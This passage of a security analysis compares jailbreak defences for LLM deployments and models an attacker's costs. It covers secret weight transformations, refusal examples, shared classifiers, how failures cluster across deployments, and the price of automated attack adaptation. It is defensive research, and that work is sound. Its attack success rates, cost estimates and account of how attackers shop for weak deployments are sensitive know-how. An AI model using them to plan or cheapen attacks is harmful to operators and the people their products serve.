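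The researchers compared this defence with several others by running their own purpose-built attack on fine-tuned versions of all eight base models. The attacker did not interact with these fine-tuned models.

| Defence | Transfer success rate, lowest to highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% to 89% | 76% |
| Filter that rejects unnatural text | 63% to 89% | 76% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 59% to 85% | 70% |
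| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 57% to 86% | 70% |
| Examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data | 52% to 75% | 65% |
| Training examples labelled with the user's intent | 47% to 72% | 60% |
| Training that disrupts harmful internal states | 48% to 67% | 59% |
| Secret transformation before fine-tuning | 16% to 34% | 26% |

The secret transformation cut the attack's average success by about two thirds, while none of the other defences cut it by even a quarter.

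The transformation has two parts. The first reorders the hidden units in the model's feed-forward blocks, each of which computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ from an input x, where σ is a fixed function applied to each unit. If P is a matrix that shuffles the units, the new weights are

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

The block computes the same values in a different order and puts them back in place at the end.

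The second part rescales the attention mechanism, which controls how much each word draws on the others. Attention compares lists of numbers called queries (Q) and keys (K), then uses the result to combine other lists called values (V), which pass through output weights W_O. For random diagonal matrices A and B,

Q′ = QA, K′ = KA⁻¹, V′ = VB, W_O′ = B⁻¹W_O

The queries and keys matter only through their product, so A cancels out. B cancels out in the same way.

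### What the transformation could be doing

Any protection must come from fine-tuning the public model and its transformed copy into models that behave differently. Before fine-tuning, every jailbreak that works on the public model should also work on the transformed copy, because both changes cancel out inside a single block. The internal states that pass from layer to layer, which Tan and colleagues' attack relies on, therefore stay the same. Tan and colleagues argue that weaknesses found on the public model don't carry over because the transformed model represents information differently, but this can't be the full explanation.

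Reordering shouldn't cause that by itself. Let θ be the weights, L the training loss and η the learning rate, and let P now stand for the reordering of all the weights. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the units, so the gradient is simply reordered too, and one training step gives

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

The right-hand side is the ordinary fine-tuned model with its units shuffled. The same holds after any number of steps, so the two models would answer any jailbreak the same way. It also holds for Adam, a widely used training algorithm, because Adam adjusts each weight separately. Rounding errors and random choices during training could still produce small differences.

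Rescaling is another matter. Suppose two weights, a and b, affect the model only through their product, and both equal 1. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, one step of ordinary gradient descent changes the product by about

−ηg(a² + b²) = −2ηg

If we multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10, the product is still 1, but the same step changes it by about −100ηg, or 50 times as much. Adam limits how far each weight can move, but the change would still be about five times as large.

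Rescaling could therefore make fine-tuning change parts of the attention mechanism much more than usual, leaving the product less like its base model. If that is how the defence works, the secrecy of the key may matter less than this disruption. When the researchers varied the learning rate on unprotected models, the attack succeeded about as often, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a uniform change in the learning rate isn't equivalent to random rescaling.

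Rescaling might also damage the model. Many models, including the Llama family, represent word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on a word's position. A then cancels out only if it multiplies both numbers in a pair by the same factor. If the factors are 2 and 1, one part of the comparison between words at different positions doubles and another part halves. The paper's equations allow A to be any diagonal matrix, and the paper doesn't discuss rotary encoding. B doesn't cause this problem because the values aren't rotated.

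The defence seems unlikely to severely damage the model's performance, at least once fine-tuning is complete. On school maths problems, Llama-2-7b scored 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. On two programming datasets, the share of answers with valid Python syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% and from 100% to 96.1%, but these tests didn't check whether the code worked.

Testing reordering and rescaling separately would help settle the question, but the paper and its appendices report no such tests. If this analysis is right, reordering alone should give almost no protection. Testing the defence against an attacker who knows the key would also show how much keeping the key secret contributes.

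The closest test was of an attacker who guesses the key. For each of three base models, the researchers applied ten random keys to the public model, fine-tuned the results and used them to build attacks. Attacks built with the best of the ten guesses succeeded 22% to 38% of the time, depending on the base model and training data. Without guessing, average success on the same three protected models was 18% to 31%. Each guess took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the attacker needed a fair amount of computing for a small gain. The test also resembles moving a jailbreak between two operators with different keys, and it suggests that a sizeable minority of jailbreaks would still work.

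The researchers didn't test an attacker who can query a protected product, though most public products allow this. On unprotected versions of Llama-2-7b, their attack worked better when it could use the target's replies. Two older attacks that use only the replies never exceeded a 5% success rate on those versions, so cutting attackers off from the base model could be very valuable there. But one of them, PAIR, succeeded 47% of the time on the DeepSeek-7b base model, and a secret key wouldn't stop an attacker from running PAIR directly against a product built on that model.

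Most operators couldn't use this defence anyway, because they only write prompts or fine-tune through a provider's service.

### Sharing one good defence

The opposite policy is to find a defence that works well and give it to everyone. Helm and colleagues tested how well defences carry over among 82 models from 24 providers. Each defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's message. The researchers tried 220 examples on each of 23 models, then applied each model's best example to other models.

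Choosing among the defences from three representative models gave 93% of the benefit of having all 23 available, or 99% under a stricter judge. The researchers conclude that three models are enough to cover the population, but they measured this with only 15 of the 82 models as targets.

Matching the defence to the model added little. When each of the 15 targets received the example chosen for the development model most similar to it, attack success fell by an average of 15.0 percentage points under the stricter judge. Giving all 15 the best single example reduced it by the same amount, although the researchers could identify that example only in hindsight. Results were similar for the 100 system prompts on one base model. Ten of the 21 versions used for development had the same best example, and choosing by similarity beat choosing at random by only one percentage point.

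This defence also made the models much less useful. With its own best example in place, the average development model answered 47% of harmless requests, down from 68%. The success rate of new attacks fell by about the same amount. The example therefore seems mainly to make a model refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found with system prompts that stress refusing.

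This study used a fixed set of attacks, so its results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, refusal examples in the prompt lowered the success of the purpose-built attack by only six points on average.

### One filter for every deployment

A provider can run a single classifier on all its customers' traffic, which protects even those that have done nothing about safety themselves. Fine-tuning a model doesn't affect a classifier that checks incoming messages, so the classifier can still block a harmful request that the fine-tuned model would no longer refuse.

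The drawback is that every deployment shares the classifier's blind spots. Dorzhiev and Liu tried three open-source detectors on 15 prompt injections and 20 harmless messages:

| Detector | Injections missed | Harmless messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 4 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| ProtectAI | 1 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Deepset | 0 of 15 | 6 of 20 |

The samples are too small to rank the detectors reliably, but they show the trade-off. A filter that blocks 30% of harmless messages would be unacceptable in most products, and a provider that ran it centrally would impose those errors on every customer.

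Anyone can download these three detectors and test attacks against them in private. A provider can keep its own classifier secret, but an attacker can still probe it through any product that uses it. After Lin and colleagues adapted their attack to a safety classifier, it got past the classifier most of the time. If a provider ran that classifier for all its customers, an attacker would have to adapt the attack only once.

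Variation between operators is therefore more useful behind a shared filter than in place of one. Prompt Guard missed the two attacks that fresh markers were most effective against on Llama 3.3 70B. A product using only Prompt Guard would have let every attempt with these attacks through to the model, but adding fresh markers would have stopped most attempts with each attack.

Operators that run open-weight models themselves don't get a provider's filter, so they have the most to gain from adding their own defences. They can install an open-source detector, but it will miss the same attacks for everyone who uses it.

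### The costs of variety

Each variation needs its own testing. The evolutionary search for system prompts took about 124,000 model answers per model (620 prompts tried on 200 jailbreaks each). Choosing the best of Helm and colleagues' 220 refusal examples took about 22,000 answers per model. Their main experiment used roughly 1.5 million answers and cost about $1,000, so choosing an example for one model cost around $15 on average. Most operators could afford that once, but they would need to repeat it after every significant change to the prompt, the weights or the base model. Testing larger models would cost more.

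Operators can save some of this effort by using results from similar deployments. Helm and colleagues predicted a deployment's vulnerability by comparing its answers to a few requests with those of deployments already tested. They measured how well the predictions identified the most vulnerable quarter of the 100 system prompts. Guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect predictions would score 1. The method scored 0.73 with 10 requests and 0.86 with 50, while a full test takes 2,622 requests.

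Variety also makes problems slower to fix. When a new jailbreak appears, a provider can update a shared filter once for all its customers. If a thousand operators rely on their own prompts or weights, each has to find out whether the jailbreak affects its product, then write and test a fix. An operator using the secret transformation also has to retrain and retest its product whenever it moves to a safer base model. The retesting would probably take longer than the retraining, since Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model in about 45 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors.

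Warnings are also less useful when every deployment is different. An operator that tries a published jailbreak and sees it fail may decide no fix is needed, even though a slightly reworded version would work.

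## What partial failure costs an attacker with many targets

If a jailbreak found on a base model fails on three quarters of the products built from it, how much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants.

Someone who wants forbidden information, such as help with a chemical weapon, needs only one deployment that will answer. If ten products each have an independent 25% chance of letting the jailbreak through, the chance that at least one does is 94%. Variety among deployments can even help the attacker, because harmless fine-tuning or an unlucky system prompt makes some products easier to jailbreak than the base model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, warns of the same problem among base models, where an attacker who meets good safeguards on one can "shop around" for another.

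The weak deployment also has to be weak in the field the attacker wants help with. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by random search, but none was universal for biological weapons. If the base model is open-weight, this attacker can ignore the deployments and work on the base model in private.

An attacker who wants a particular company's data, or control of its agent, gains nothing from jailbreaking a weaker product elsewhere. If the jailbreak fails on that company's deployment, the attacker has to do the extra work of adapting it or finding another.

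An attacker may also target many deployments at once, for example by planting an instruction on a web page that many companies' agents read. Each deployment where the instruction fails reduces the attacker's total by only one. If the same prompt works on 25% of 1,000 deployments, the attacker still compromises 250 of them.

### Using several prompts

An attacker with many targets needn't stop at one prompt. In the following illustrative calculation, each of several prompts works on 25% of the 1,000 deployments. If the failures are independent, the share that five prompts break between them is

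1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

But failures may cluster, with some deployments resisting nearly everything and others resisting very little. One way to represent this is to give each deployment its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In a Beta(0.25, 0.75) distribution the average is still 25%, but about 28% of deployments let through fewer than one prompt in 100, and about 6% let through more than nine in ten. Five prompts then break

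1 − (0.75/1 × 1.75/2 × 2.75/3 × 3.75/4 × 4.75/5) = 46%

In the most extreme case, every prompt works on the same quarter of the deployments and no others, so extra prompts don't compromise any more of them.

| Prompts | Independent failures | Clustered, Beta(0.25, 0.75) | Completely clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 763 | 464 | 250 |
| 10 | 944 | 545 | 250 |
| 20 | 997 | 616 | 250 |
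| 100 | 1,000 | 742 | 250 |

With Beta clustering, the attacker would need about 140 prompts to break as many deployments as five prompts break when failures are independent.

Clustering of failures can matter more than the average transfer rate. If operators halve the rate to 12.5% but failures stay independent, five prompts break 487 of 1,000 deployments and 20 break 931. At the original 25% rate with Beta clustering, five prompts break 464 and 20 break 616. When failures are independent, every deployment has some weakness, and an attacker with enough different prompts will find most of them. Variety that only changes which prompts work therefore gives little lasting protection. The attacker is limited by a group of deployments that are hard to break with any prompt.

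The same numbers apply to an attacker with a single target. The chance that at least one of five prompts works is 76% under independence and 46% under the Beta distribution. If all five fail, the sixth still has a 25% chance under independence but only about a 4% chance under the Beta distribution, because a target that resists five prompts is more likely to be one of the strong ones.

Clustering is no help against the attacker who wants information. That attacker can look for the 6% of deployments that let almost everything through.

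### How much real failures cluster

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same Beta calculation to repeated attacks on one model, with the success rate varying between harmful requests instead of deployments. When the number of attempts n is large, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α is the first of the two Beta parameters. The attacks studied often had α below 1, so this share fell much more slowly than it would have if every request had been equally hard.

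An attack's average success rate on a single attempt can therefore be misleading. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini started out behind another but overtook it by the 15th attempt.

Some requests may be almost impossible to break. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack on a defended Llama model that succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and on 67% of requests within 100 attempts. If every request had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on about 99% within 100 attempts. A Beta distribution alone fitted the data badly because many requests withstood all 100 attempts, so the researchers added a group with a success rate of exactly zero. If some deployments also have a success rate of zero, an attacker can't break every deployment, however many prompts they try.

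The evidence on deployments themselves is mixed. Tan and colleagues tested ordinary suffixes on five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b, using 100 prompts for each, and the success rates differed no more than they would by chance. Under the Beta distribution above, they would typically fall about 30 percentage points above or below the average. Products from separate companies may well differ more than these five versions did.

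Helm and colleagues' 100 system prompts differed more, but more than a fifth of the attacks succeeded against even the strictest prompt by the researchers' lenient count.

Attack failures were somewhat clustered on the same custom GPTs. Under 0.5% of the chatbots resisted all seven attacks, but probably none would have if the attacks had failed independently. None of this evidence shows a large group of deployments that resist every attack, so the 46% figure may be optimistic for operators.

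The attacker's prompts can also be too similar. Timm and colleagues allow for this by measuring how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks shares, as a fraction of all the techniques the two use between them. If k equally good jailbreaks all overlap by a fraction ρ, their formula counts them as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

distinct jailbreaks. Five that overlap by half count as only about 1.7. An attacker who makes small changes to one idea should therefore expect less from five prompts than the independent calculation suggests.

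### The cost of one compromised deployment

A success rate is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual measure counts a jailbreak that took one query the same as one that used the whole query budget. The paper proposes discounting slow successes, but the discount never exceeds 20% in its experiments, so the score still doesn't show how much effort an attack would take.

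*TRACE* (2026) has a more useful measure, the average effort per attempt divided by the success rate. It rates a defence by how many times it multiplies that cost. For an attacker who prepares prompts on the base model and sends them to one deployment without feedback, the multiplier is simply

1 / conditional transfer rate

because each working prompt costs the same to find, and only that fraction carries over. A conditional rate of 25% therefore means four times the work. On Tan and colleagues' versions of Llama-2-7b, fine-tuning multiplied the cost by about 1.8 for ordinary suffixes and 1.25 for the attack designed to survive it.

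With many targets, the attacker can share the cost of the search. Let S be the cost of finding the jailbreak, M the number of deployments, and q the share that the ready-made jailbreak breaks. Let e be the cost of reaching one deployment, including any account, and a the cost of adapting the jailbreak to one deployment where it failed. If adaptation works with probability r, the number of compromised deployments is

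K = M[q + (1 − q)r]

and the average cost of each is

S/K + M[e + (1 − q)a]/K

The first term is the search cost per success. The second is the cost of reaching and adapting to individual targets, including those where adaptation failed. Each additional deployment compromised through adaptation costs a/r, so a rational attacker keeps adapting only while a deployment is worth more than a/r.

### What attacks cost

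Searching for a jailbreak on a small open-weight model is cheap. Tan and colleagues report an average of about 10 minutes per prompt for GCG on Llama-2-7b and about three minutes for their own attack, which also needs two or three minutes of preparation per base model. If one graphics processor at an assumed $3 an hour does the work, the prompts cost about $0.50 and $0.15. These are the costs per successful answer:

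| Attack on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b | Success rate | Time per success | Cost at $3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG on the base model, then transfer | 24.4% | 41 minutes | $2.05 |
| GCG directly on the fine-tuned version | 47.4% | 21 minutes | $1.05 |
| Purpose-built attack, no contact with the target | 69.6% | 4 minutes | $0.22 |

The direct GCG search takes less work for one target, but the attacker needs the target's private weights. With two targets, even an attacker who has the weights would do about as well by searching on the base model, because each suffix found there can be tried on both.

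The purpose-built attack needs other fine-tuned versions of the model. An attacker who couldn't download them could train four in about 24 processor-hours, which would cost $72 at the same assumed price. Each guess at the secret key in Tan and colleagues' defence would cost about $36.

All these times are for a single harmful request. An attacker with ten questions needs ten prompts, unless one jailbreak works for all of them. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of such a jailbreak on hosted frontier models. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker has to try and by the number of attempts each one needs. They assumed the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and runs the rest on about 100.

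That quick screening saves most of the money, cutting the estimated cost for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102. Across all fields, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the two strongest models. These estimates are for an attacker who already has the researchers' software, and they exclude attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

Expertise can replace a lot of searching. Random combinations of known techniques produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 about once in 16 tries, while 385 of the 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester worked. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from one in 56 to almost one in two. The tester hadn't tailored the combinations to either model, so someone who did might do better.

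### How cheaply software can adapt an attack

Language models can now do much of the rewriting. *The Trojan Example* (2025) describes an attack in which one model targets another, rewriting the prompt for up to five rounds. At listed prices, with GPT-4o as the target, all five rounds cost about 1.9 cents. The rewriting cost about a hundredth of a cent per round, and nearly all the rest went to the target's answers, which the operator normally pays for on a public chatbot.

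Some targets take much more effort than others. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports an automated method that eventually succeeded on every request it tried, across 40 models. The median number of rounds was in single digits for 31 of them. But among eleven models of about the same size, the average ranged from 1.6 rounds to 55, and a few difficult requests accounted for much of the total. An attacker with many targets can give up on the hard ones, so the median is a better guide to that attacker's effort than the average.

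We can make a rough calculation by assuming that ready-made jailbreaks work on 25% of deployments, that adaptation works half the time, and that reaching a deployment costs nothing. Based on these published prices, adaptation costs 1.85 cents per target.

| Cost of finding the jailbreak | One target | 1,000 targets, no adaptation | 1,000 targets, with adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $58 | $93 | $0.23 | $0.12 |
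| $278 | $445 | $1.11 | $0.47 |
| $14,200 | $22,720 | $56.80 | $22.74 |

All the figures are average costs per compromised deployment. A shared base model is attractive to attack because an expensive jailbreak costs little per deployment when the attacker can spread its cost over hundreds of them, even if most block the original version. Because adapting the jailbreak costs so little, blocking the original version on every deployment would raise the last figure only from about $23 to $28.

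Small practical costs could easily exceed the cost of adaptation. If each deployment requires a $1 account, the attacker pays an extra $1.60 per success with adaptation and $4 without it. A bank's assistant that only customers can use would cost much more to reach.

The assumption that adaptation works half the time is also doubtful. The two older attacks that used only the target's replies succeeded at most 5% of the time on Tan and colleagues' versions of Llama-2-7b. At that rate, each success takes at least 20 adaptations on average, instead of two.

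The 1.9-cent figure comes from an attack on a bare model, where the attacker only has to get a harmful answer. Taking control of a company's agent may also require learning which tools it has and getting past human approvals. If that takes a person an hour at $100 and works half the time, each further successful attack costs $200 on average. Someone running a mass attack would probably settle for the first 250 deployments, but someone after one company's customer records would pay the $200. Customisation is most useful against mass attacks when adapting the attack to each deployment requires a person.

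### When extra attempts are risky

Messages cost very little. Helm and colleagues' experiments cost about 0.07 cents per model call, so sending five prompts to each of 1,000 deployments would cost about $3.30. The risk of being caught can cost far more. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of losing an account that costs $10 to replace, the expected loss is 10 cents per attempt, about 150 times the price of the message.

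Detection also turns a delay into a real chance of stopping the attacker. Let p be the chance that an attempt works, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. If attempts are independent, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With no detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed as long as p, the chance that each attempt works, is above zero. Cutting p from 25% to 5% only raises the average number of attempts from four to 20. But if each failure has a one-in-five chance of getting the attacker shut out, the same cut lowers the chance of ever succeeding from 63% to 21%. Failed transfer therefore protects an operator much more if the operator notices failed attacks, and the surveys of AI engineers suggest that many don't look for them.

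Automated searches for jailbreaks are easier to notice than single messages. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found that their attack on deployed safeguards set off many alarms during the search. They recommend monitoring groups of queries as well as individual ones.

A provider that hosts many deployments could notice the same prompt arriving at hundreds of them, which no single operator could do. But it usually sees the operators' accounts and not the attacker's, so it would need the operators' help to ban the attacker. Operators that run open-weight models on their own machines have no provider that can compare prompts across deployments. Their attackers can also do most of the search for a jailbreak on a downloaded copy of the base model, and risk detection only when they send prompts to a real product.
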